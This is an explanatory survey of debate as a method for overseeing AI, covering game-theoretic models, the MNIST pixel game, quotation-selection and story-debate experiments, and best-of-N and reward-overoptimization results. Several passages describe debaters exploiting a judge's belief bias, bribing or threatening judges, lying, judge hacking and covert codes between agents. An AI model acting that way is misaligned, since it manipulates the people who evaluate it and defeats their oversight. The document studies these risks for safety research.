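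A judge who doesn't have time to hear every fact has to learn more from each one. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener should do this with five equally important facts and time to hear only two. The listener wants to know which side most of the five facts support. The debaters can't lie and can reveal only facts in their own favour. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead the listener to the wrong answer.

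If only one debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable facts, the listener errs in ten cases. The errors fall to four if the debater must instead show two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, which anyone with three favourable facts can do. The best rule gives five errors when debaters speak at the same time and three when they take turns.

The best turn-taking rules are odd. In one of them, if the first debater reveals fact 1, the second can win only by replying with fact 2. Facts 1 and 3 don't defeat each other, although both carry the same information about the majority. The listener treats the choice of reply as information, so replying with the wrong fact counts as an admission that the debater didn't have the right one.

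Glazer and Rubinstein think people already argue this way. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok by choosing equally good evidence of improvement from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another question, an opponent had cited a report on Tuesday's television programmes, and 69% of 58 students preferred answering with Wednesday's report to answering with Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday would suggest that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

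The same idea can fix the three-turn debate about 11 facts if the facts are numbered and the judge announces that anyone who reveals a fact concedes all the lower-numbered facts they haven't revealed. If the no facts are numbers 3, 6, 9 and 11, the "no" debater does best to reveal 3, 6 and 9. That concedes six yes facts, which is a majority, so the judge becomes certain of yes after seeing three yes facts and three no facts, as before. The rule can also backfire. If the no facts are numbers 1 to 4, the judge ends up only 31% confident in yes.

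Letting debaters make claims that could be false brings a bigger improvement. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a version in which one debater lists enough facts for a majority, and the other wins by showing that one of them is wrong. In the 11-fact case, the "yes" debater would name six facts and the "no" debater would need to reveal only one. The verdict would always be correct, even though the judge sees at most one fact. Kovařík and Carey consider claims of this kind an especially promising extension of feature debates. But when the list is true, the judge sees no facts, so the verdict depends entirely on how the judge interprets the opponent's failure to object.

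### Debaters who act on the judge's bias

Judges in these models may start from a bad prior or ignore motives, but they give each piece of evidence its proper weight, which people often fail to do. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues expected optimal debaters to try to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

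When a judge is biased, the result depends on which debater finds it easier to change the judge's habits, as Irving and colleagues said. As an invented example, suppose the judge starts at odds of 4 to 1 against the truth, and the evidence in the debate favours the truth by 16 to 1. A judge who gives the evidence full weight ends at 4 to 1 for the truth, or 80% confidence in it. A biased judge gives evidence against their own view only half its weight on a logarithmic scale, so 16 to 1 counts as 4 to 1 and the judge ends at 50%. That rises to 67% if the honest debater can raise the weight to three-quarters, and falls to 33% if the dishonest debater can lower it to one-quarter.

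If the numbers are reversed, the judge starts at 4 to 1 for the truth and the dishonest debater has selected facts that point the other way by 16 to 1. The honest debater now benefits from a more biased judge, because the bias protects a true belief. So the remark holds for questions on which the judge starts out wrong. Debaters are trained on both kinds of question and rewarded for winning. If judges start out right on most training questions, a debater could learn to appeal to what they already believe, which would do the most damage on questions where the judge most needs correcting.

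Psychology research doesn't settle whether belief bias is easier to reduce or to increase. Irving and colleagues cite work in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked about knowledge rather than belief. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and one did not. Another found that strong negative emotions reduced it. A debater could control some of these conditions, for example by making an argument long enough to hurry the judge or frightening enough to upset them. A developer would therefore not want a model to learn some of the methods that reduce bias.

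Irving and colleagues list several remedies, such as majority votes, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and not using debate for questions that people judge badly. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater could bribe or threaten the judge, which these remedies might not prevent. The debater wouldn't need to be able to follow through, as long as the judge believed it could.

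### How the judge should decide

So far, the judge has always reported what they believe at the end of the debate. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that this rule, though natural, gives debaters poor incentives early and late in training.

His example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the list and state a sum for each half, as in the prime-counting debate. Early in training, both debaters make many false claims, so the judge has no reason to trust either set of sums. Catching one debater in a false claim is weak evidence that the other has the right total. A judge who reports an honest opinion will often not change it, and so will not reward a debater who starts to argue well.

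Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. As they become more honest, the judge's honest opinion gives them less incentive to stay honest. Suppose the first debater to answer can choose the best answer, and the judge has learned that this answer is right 95% of the time. The second debater then exposes a false statement by the first. Even if debaters with wrong answers are five times as likely to make such a statement, the judge should still be 79% confident in the first answer. If the judge rules for the likelier answer, the first debater loses nothing by lying.

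Demski also considered rules that depart from the judge's opinion. Under one, the judge accepts any claim that nobody refutes, but this rewards whoever speaks last. Under another, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. Irving and colleagues similarly suggested that judges punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it. Demski worried that a debater could avoid risk under the second rule by explaining nothing. For example, a debater who only repeats the total, without splitting the sum, gives the opponent nothing to attack.

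Christiano replied that the judge's rule should depend on how much of the debate is left. If no turns are left, the judge gives their best guess. If turns are left and no one has challenged a claim, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended their claims in the remaining turns. If a debater challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim and the judge decides based only on that claim. Under this rule, a debater who justifies an answer beats one who does not. False justifications may succeed at first, but opponents learn to challenge them. Christiano acknowledged that it was still an open research question how much a judge can infer from a claim being defensible for a given number of turns. He also thought that if debate works, and judges believe it does, this rule will end up agreeing with their honest opinions.

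In the five-fact game, Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar agreement. They designed the best rule as if the listener had committed to it in advance, then showed that a listener free to decide after the debate could also follow it in equilibrium. That listener knows exactly how the debaters play, but a judge of half-trained models does not.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the rule that judges give their honest opinion. She suggested training the debaters on human debates first, so that the judge has something to reward from the start, and using yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, so that the judge can't know in advance which debater is likely to be right. Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduced his concern. But they also rule out an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth. He had also heard the objection that yes-or-no questions exclude "it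 depends", the form that many useful answers take.

Participants in the discussion also proposed ways to keep free answers. One was to hide from the judge which debater answered first, although the debaters could then argue about who it was. Scott Garrabrant proposed giving the debaters unrelated claims to defend and having the judge decide which side argued better.

Demski still had doubts about arguments too large for the judge to read. A dishonest debater could argue in a circle longer than the debate, or place a flaw so deep in the argument that the opponent runs out of turns before reaching it. Christiano answered that a judge should be unsure of any claim that the last turn leaves unsupported, and that this should make the judge less sure of the original answer too. Demski thought debate could meet his objections if it aimed only at answers that someone can explain to the judge in full.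 Christiano said he mostly cared about the more ambitious version.

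## Tree search and the selection of evidence that cannot be faked

If debaters can reveal facts but cannot invent them, the judge does not have to check whether the evidence is true. Irving and colleagues tested a game of this kind in 2018, using images because the language models of the time were too weak to argue. Two players see a picture that is hidden from the judge, and each move shows the judge one true pixel. The game is close to a feature debate, except that the judge was trained on data and the players have to search for good moves.

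### The digit game

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. Irving and colleagues first trained an image classifier to recognise digits from only the position and brightness of a few randomly chosen nonzero (non-black) pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels, and a second classifier, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

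Irving and colleagues then froze the classifier and made it the judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels until the judge had six, or four in the shorter game. The researchers kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the players would have required telling it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can do that.

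The experiment used two versions of the game. In one, the liar must commit to a false digit before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge compares only the scores of the two claimed digits. In the other, the liar doesn't have to commit, and it wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. This liar can start out making a 5 look like a 3 and switch to an 8 when that looks easier.

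### Choosing a pixel by search

The players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many ways the game could continue and returns more often to the ones that have gone well. For each move, the search works as follows.

1. Starting from the pixels already revealed, pick a next pixel, then a reply, and continue to the end of the game.
2. Ask the judge which player wins with those pixels.
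3. Record the result at every position along the way.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, then play the pixel that the search tried most often.

Each repetition is called a rollout. The search needs a rule for choosing pixels in step 1, and Irving and colleagues took theirs from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. They print this part of it:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position, a is a move, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that move. The sum is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. They set c to 1 and P to one divided by the number of nonzero pixels, so every pixel starts out equal. U is large for moves that the search has rarely tried. On its own, U would spread the rollouts evenly regardless of who won, so AlphaGo Zero adds it to the move's average result and picks the move with the highest total.

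Suppose a digit has 100 nonzero pixels, the search has tried 400 moves from the current position, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A pixel tried 19 times with an average of 0.58 scores 0.58 + 0.01 = 0.59. A pixel tried three times with an average of 0.55 scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, so the search tries that pixel next.

With 100 pixels there are about 860 billion possible six-move games, so the search can only sample them when it chooses an opening move. With two moves left there are 9,120 continuations, which 10,000 rollouts can nearly cover.

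The judge scores every rollout, so the players never mispredict its response to a finished set of pixels. A trained debater would have to learn to predict that response and would sometimes be wrong. Irving and colleagues chose this set-up to model the limiting case where debaters make no such errors.

To model commitment, they played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Playing nine games also gives the liar nine chances at a lucky search, so they averaged three searches for each lie.

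### What the honest player won

The table shows how often the honest player won, along with the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Liar free to change the lie, honest player first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| Liar free to change the lie, honest player second | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Liar free to change the lie, mean | 59.7% | 74.4% |
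| Liar committed, honest player first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Liar committed, honest player second | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Liar committed, mean | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Both players played only to win, and both benefited from being able to test every idea on the judge. The judge was still more accurate than it was with random pixels. When they announced the work, Irving and colleagues explained this by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. In one of their examples, a dishonest player claims that a 5 is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which fits both digits. The honest player answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

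The player who moves second has an advantage because it has seen one more of its opponent's pixels. If the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest move. The second player also makes the last move, which it can choose without looking ahead. In the four-pixel game, the advantage was 17 points when the liar could change its lie, but only about three when it had to commit to one.

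The judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but liars did best by claiming an 8 or a 9, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably explain this. Players may reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player can't show the best proof that a digit isn't an 8, which would be a black spot where an 8 has a white stroke. The liars therefore found a systematic weakness in the game even though every pixel was genuine.

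The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% also overstates the gain, because the two figures come from different tests. With random pixels, the judge has to score the true digit above all nine others. Against a committed liar, the honest player has to rule out only one digit per game and can choose pixels for that purpose. The games without commitment make a fairer comparison, since the judge again chooses among ten digits. In those games, the gain was 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. It was under three points with four pixels when the honest player moved first.

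### What a lone honest player would do

Another reason random pixels are a weak comparison is that nobody who knew the digit and wanted to help the judge would pick pixels at random. Comparing debate with a single honest player who chooses all six pixels to help the judge as much as possible would show what the rivalry contributes.

In the game without commitment, adding a rival to an honest player with perfect search cannot raise the judge's accuracy. Whenever a debate ends with the judge naming the right digit, the honest player could have revealed the same six pixels alone. Debate includes a rival because nobody knows beforehand whether the adviser is honest, and a lone liar would choose all six pixels. Running the game with a lone liar would measure how much damage the rival prevents. Irving and colleagues report no runs with a lone player, honest or lying.

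*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison for a judge that learns together with the players. The judge is a classifier called Arthur, trained on MNIST pixels chosen by two selectors. Merlin tries to help Arthur name the right class, and Morgana tries to trick it into naming a wrong one. Arthur sees one selector's pixels at a time, doesn't know whose they are, and may answer "Don't know!".

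When Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur with Merlin alone, Arthur made few errors even with pixels that carried little information about the digit. The two had in effect developed a code. The paper illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. If Merlin always shows a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island, Arthur gets every picture right without ever seeing a boat. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat picture. With Morgana in training, the code disappeared and the chosen pixels became informative, but Arthur made more errors than with Merlin alone when shown only a few pixels.

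They found the same thing in census records. They trained Arthur to tell men from women, let Merlin show one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which type of fact he was shown. Once they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

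Codes like these could not develop in the 2018 game because the judge learned nothing from the players, but debate may not remove them if the judge does learn. In a counterexample by Wäldchen and colleagues, each case is a pair of numbers, and each number is equally common in both classes. The pair (5, 4) belongs to one class and (5, 6) to the other. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes the largest pair that fits, so if Merlin shows 5, Arthur concludes that the pair is (5, 6). Morgana can only repeat that number or complete the pair, so Arthur is always right. This is enough if the judge only needs the answer, but an outsider checking the evidence would learn nothing about the class from the number shown.

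### One pixel and unlimited talk

Irving and colleagues also designed a game in which players can lie. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal one pixel over the whole debate, and that pixel is guaranteed to be genuine.

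In their example, Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat and that a small rectangle marks its green eye. Bob, who is arguing that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the eye, and marks a thin rectangle where there would be more green if Bob were right. Bob has to lie again to explain why the green is missing. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single point, and Alice reveals that point.

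The judge can learn a lot from one pixel because, as in the debates about 11 facts, what a debater chooses not to reveal is also evidence. If Alice claims that a point is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right.

Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment and report no win rate, but they played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar, because it is hard for a person to make up a detailed and consistent lie. AI systems could be much better at inventing details quickly, so honesty may not have the same advantage when they play.

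### Sentences chosen to convince a model

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used quotations as evidence, which are much closer than pixels to what people usually argue about. Their agents quoted sentences from a text, and the researchers then tested the quotations on people. The questions came from two sets of English reading exams for Chinese students. RACE has articles with four answer choices per question, and DREAM has short dialogues with three. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to be plausible.

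The judge was a model that answered from the selected sentences instead of the whole passage. Perez and colleagues tried several judges, from simple word-matching methods to BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They assigned an agent to each answer, right or wrong, and the agent looked for the sentences that would most raise the judge's confidence in that answer. They built two kinds of agent:

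- A search agent tries every sentence on the judge and keeps the most effective one.
- A learned agent is a BERT model trained to predict how each sentence would affect the judge. Training it requires the judge's reactions but no correct answers.

An agent working alone can find support for almost any answer. In one DREAM dialogue, a man predicts that machines will become hard to tell apart from people, and the question is what the speakers are discussing. For each of the three possible answers, an agent found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer.

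Perez and colleagues first tested people on 100 questions each from the RACE and DREAM exam sets. Participants saw the question, the possible answers and one sentence chosen by an agent or a human annotator. On RACE, they picked the answer the sentence was chosen to support 42.0% of the time when the best agent chose it, compared with 41.6% when human annotators did and 25% by chance. On DREAM, the best agent reached 52.3%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Sentences chosen to convince a model therefore also made people more likely to pick the agent's answer.

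The figures for right and wrong answers show whether it worked better for the truth.

| How often people chose the agent's answer | No sentence | Best agent's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, agent's answer right | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| RACE, agent's answer wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| DREAM, agent's answer right | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| DREAM, agent's answer wrong | 28.4% | 38.7% |

Perez and colleagues conclude that agents support right answers more easily than wrong ones, noting that on RACE the best agent succeeded more than twice as often with right answers. But people already preferred the right answers before they saw any evidence. On RACE, the sentence the agent quoted multiplied the odds of choosing its answer by nearly the same factor whether the answer was right (about 2.7) or wrong (about 2.4). On DREAM, right answers had a clear advantage, with a factor of about 5 compared with 1.6 for wrong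 ones. Even when agents cannot invent quotations, then, how much their evidence favors right answers seems to depend on the text.

Comparing the two kinds of agent also gives a hint about judge hacking. With the same BERT judge on RACE, the search agent persuaded people 38.4% of the time and the best learned agent 42.0%. Perez and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the model because of some quirk but that people don't accept as evidence. The learned agent has to predict the judge's reactions, so it tends to miss quirks that are hard to predict. If this explanation is right, a debater that predicts its judge slightly less accurately can be more useful to everyone else. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference was 3.6 points on 100 questions and almost zero on DREAM.

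Sentences chosen to persuade one judge model also persuaded others. On RACE, the best learned agents got other judges to choose their answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But every agent was most persuasive with the judge it had targeted, and this was especially true of search agents.

### Agents in competition

In a second test, the agents for all the answers chose one sentence each, and people saw the chosen sentences together. They read 3.3 sentences per question on RACE instead of the full passage's 18.2, and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM. With the best agents for each exam set, they answered 73.2% of RACE questions and 83.8% of DREAM questions correctly. With the full passages they got 82.3% and 93.0%, and with no passage 52.5% and 43.3%.

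This experiment comes closer to the comparison missing from the MNIST work, because Perez and colleagues also selected about as many sentences by methods that involved no competition. Sentences picked by people led to 73.5% correct answers on RACE and 82.3% on DREAM, about the same as the best competing agents. Sentences picked by a word-matching method for their similarity to the question led to 69.7% and 79.1%. Perez and colleagues tested eight kinds of competing agents on both exam sets, and only half of the 16 results were better than word matching. One kind of agent did better on both sets, by 0.2 points on RACE and 4.7 on DREAM, but with so few questions, differences of a few points could be chance. The experiment shows that people can get most answers right from evidence chosen by competing agents, but it gives little reason to think that the competition made the evidence better.

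Competition did help a model with material unlike its training data. Perez and colleagues trained a BERT judge on short RACE passages and tested it on long ones. It answered 44.1% of questions correctly with the whole passage, 44.7% with random sentences, and up to 50.2% with sentences chosen by competing agents. Selected sentences also raised the accuracy of a judge trained on middle-school questions from 50.7% to 53.0% on high-school questions. But on easier questions, which could be answered by matching words, the judge did worse with the selected sentences than with the full passage.

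### Later debates over fixed evidence

In more recent work, models argue about the evidence as well as select it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models see an image that the judge cannot, and each defends an answer to a question about it. The set-up resembles the cat-or-dog game, except that debaters cannot show the judge a pixel. They are instructed to build their case on observations such as the position, colour and size of objects, but the judge receives only their descriptions and can check a false one only against what the other debater says.

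Another option is to check the evidence before the judge reads it. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes ScamCourt, a system for detecting scam videos in which a prosecution argues that a video is a scam and a defence argues that it isn't. Each side gives an opening and a rebuttal, and a checker then tests whether every citation refers to the supplied material. The judge also has the original video, so it can check claims about what the video shows. Unlike the judge in the MNIST game, ScamCourt's judge is not limited to what the debaters reveal, and it is trained on debates. The developers treat a genuine citation and a justified conclusion as separate requirements, since a debater can quote accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

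*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines that second problem using detective stories with known solutions. Two language models accuse different suspects, drawing on the same fixed pool of evidence. They may interpret the evidence differently but may not invent facts. Each debater first presents facts that favour its side without interpreting them, then argues from them, and finally rebuts the other side without adding evidence. The experimenters then test whether changing how one side argues can shift the verdict toward it. They conclude that cognitive biases compromise debate despite these limits on evidence.

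## Choosing the most persuasive arguments without retraining the model

In the digit game, each move was one of about a hundred pixels, so a search could try thousands of continuations on the judge. A debater who writes in English has far too many possible moves to search this way. With best-of-N, the debater writes a limited number of versions of an argument, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge finds most persuasive. This takes less compute than training and works on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change. It also avoids a problem that often arises in training runs, where a bad result may come from either the debate rules or badly chosen training settings.

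### What best-of-N can and cannot reach

Suppose a model has written N arguments and the judge has scored all of them. Best-of-n means drawing n of these at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeping the draw with the highest score. If rank 1 is the worst argument and rank N the best, the chance of ending up with the argument of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 arguments and ten draws, the top argument is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw, and one of the top ten is chosen 89% of the time. Experimenters can therefore generate one large pool of arguments and then calculate how likely each argument is to be chosen under weaker or stronger selection.

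Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared this kind of selection with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. They measured how far each method moves a model's outputs from where they started, using a quantity called KL divergence. It is zero when nothing has changed, and for best-of-n it equals

log n − (n−1)/n

This divergence is 1.4 for n = 10 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so 6,000 times as many samples increase it only about sevenfold. Best-of-n always searches close to the original model. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

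Best-of-N can therefore rarely select behaviour that the original model almost never shows. If a model makes up a quotation in one of every 1,000 arguments, a set of 16 arguments contains a made-up quotation only 1.6% of the time. Best-of-N would choose one that rarely even if the judge always fell for it, whereas a trained model could learn to make up quotations in every debate. Best-of-N also can't reveal habits that help a model win across many questions, such as the "universal judge-hacking" behaviours that Arcadia Alignment worry training could select for.

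Best-of-N can still show a judge being exploited. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the role of the human, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and selected outputs with the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell, following

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the imitation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150. Best-of-10 reaches 0.83, and best-of-60,000 falls back to 0.66. An experimenter who stopped at best-of-10 would see only improvement.

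How far selection can usefully go depends on how much the judge knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, and outputs that may move by a KL divergence of at most K. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K passes log M, the reward model provides no more information, and further selection may exploit its errors. Doubling the largest possible gain requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Debate instead gives the judge new evidence about each question, rather than more examples beforehand.

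### Debates about hidden stories

Khan and colleagues ran an early test of whether selecting for persuasion makes debates more truthful. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge saw the question and both answers but not the story. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. In the consultancy condition, a single adviser could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge read about as much as in a debate.

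The strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that also had no access to the story, chose the version it rated most persuasive.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

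In a tournament of 20 debaters, each debater earned a higher rating when it defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge picked the correct answer more often when the debater's rating was higher. Stronger debaters also made Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo more accurate as judges, although neither had helped select the arguments. This suggests that the benefit was not limited to GPT-4-Turbo, which had both selected the arguments and judged the original debates.

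The table shows how often judges chose correctly when GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge chose between two answers, so its 48% accuracy was no better than guessing. The same judge reached 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between these two scores.

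In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments lowered judge accuracy, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. Part of this effect may come from the judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who worked on a follow-up study said that the model judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defended wrong answers, so a judge that believes 90% of all consultants must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, which alone limits its accuracy to 60%. The speaker added that debate kept its advantage in the follow-up study, which used a better-calibrated judge.

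The human judges were harder to fool. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges gave 953 verdicts in the final test and were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Letting them question the debaters did not change their accuracy, which surprised the researchers because judges could have used the questions to resolve their main doubts.

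The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Model judges tended to be overconfident, while people watching debates were slightly underconfident. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. This suggests that better debaters could have raised accuracy further.

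Another experiment may help explain why selecting for persuasion helped. The model judge did better when debaters could only quote than when they could quote and argue, and it did worst when they could only argue. This suggests that verified quotations helped the right side, while free text helped the wrong one. Stronger debaters also used longer quotations and made up fewer of them. Debaters in this game were therefore persuasive at least partly because they used evidence they couldn't fake.

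Without that check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that developers had already trained these models to be honest, and that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Some of the honest debaters' advantage may therefore come from their opponents' reluctance to lie. Best-of-16 can't show what would happen if training removed that reluctance, because it only chooses among arguments that the reluctant model writes.

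The other limit is that the debaters had information the judge didn't. A judge who has never seen the story learns a lot from a single well-chosen sentence, even if the debate doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues note that in similar earlier experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when judges could read the passage. To find out whether debate also helps a judge reason, researchers have to give the judge all the information the debaters have.

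### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment tried this on three kinds of problem whose answers a computer can check: competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal mathematical proofs (miniF2F-LEAN). The proposer wrote its own solution instead of being given an answer to defend. Arcadia measured the accuracy of the proposer's solutions, whereas Khan and colleagues had measured the judge's accuracy. The Arcadia researchers built a tree for each problem.

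1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, writes 50 solutions.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution. The prompt forbids the critic to concede that the solution is correct.
3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. The prompt forbids the proposer to concede that the solution is wrong.
4. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba, reads each complete exchange and gives the probability that the solution is correct.

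This takes about 52,500 calls to the debater for each question, at a cost of around $500. Judging adds about $3.

The scoring starts at the end of the tree and works backwards. For each critique, the best-of-n formula gives more weight to rebuttals that the judge scored highly, and the weighted average becomes the critique's value. For each solution, the formula gives more weight to the critiques with the lowest values, because the critic's goal is to lower the solution's score. This gives each solution a value, and the proposer's selection favours the highest. This is a min-max calculation, in which one player minimises the score that the other maximises. Arcadia Alignment can set the strength of selection separately at each level, for instance by pairing a best-of-10 proposer with a critic that makes one critique at random.

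An invented case shows why the critic's choice can matter. A correct solution and a wrong one each face two critiques, and the judge gives these scores:

| | First critique | Second critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the critic always makes the first critique, the proposer should submit the wrong solution, which scores 0.9. If the critic picks the more damaging critique, the wrong solution drops to 0.3 and the correct one to 0.6, so the proposer should submit the correct one. A best-of-2 critic finds the more damaging critique three-quarters of the time. The correct solution then scores 0.65 and the wrong one 0.45, so the proposer should still submit the correct one.

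The results depended on the task:

- On programming problems, adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy that came from selecting with the judge alone, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
- On grid puzzles, selection with the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding debate rounds raised it further.
- On formal proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal made the proposer win more often and be correct less often.

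Extra rounds also add text, so the researchers compared debate with a proposer that had no critic but the same amount of additional thinking. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Arcadia Alignment also tested whether a critic selected for winning would improve the results further. The opponent's strength is central to the argument for debate, but the researchers found no significant gain. The proposer was about as accurate against a critic that made one prompted critique at random as against a best-of-10 critic, but the test was too small to settle the question. The main experiment used 28 questions, ten of them programming problems, and stronger selection makes each estimate noisier because it then depends mostly on a few critiques. A second set of 30 questions, which the researchers chose with less regard to difficulty,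 showed similar trends.

In a follow-up posted under the study, scoring each solution by its average result over many ordinary critiques raised accuracy a lot. Picking the harshest of the same critiques added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The invented case fits this, because the correct solution also has the higher average score, 0.7 to 0.6.

Judging each solution by its harshest critique should help most when only a rare critique exposes the flaw. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 after each of nine critiques and 0.1 after a tenth, but gives a correct solution 0.7 after all ten. Ranking by average score would pick the wrong solution, by 0.82 to 0.7, while ranking by lowest score would pick the correct one. If none of the critiques exposes the flaw, the harshest is the one that misleads the judge most, and relying on it may mean rejecting the correct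 solution.

Arcadia Alignment found that a stronger critic made the proposer more accurate on five of the ten programming problems, because the critic was better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no such input, and selecting critiques lowered accuracy.

One of the five problems concerns a random walk on a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each. The program has to calculate how many steps the walker needs, on average, to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula that matched the question's only example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, decided that the formula matched them, and still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and claimed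 that the right answer was 4. With this critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The stronger critique was right that the formula fails on this case, but it also gave the wrong number. The correct number is five, because the walker takes one step to reach the first point and then, on average, four more to reach the other. The judge reached the correct verdict through a faulty calculation, and it would probably have reacted the same way if the critic had made a similar mistake about a correct program.

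The set-up may also have made the critics look worse than they are. To save money, the researchers turned off the model's private reasoning, so a critic often made mistaken criticisms and withdrew them before it came to a real flaw. By then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

Success in a tree also doesn't guarantee success in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that the incentives at a game's equilibrium don't reliably carry over to agents trained on that game. Arcadia Alignment treats a good best-of-N result as necessary but not sufficient for training to work.

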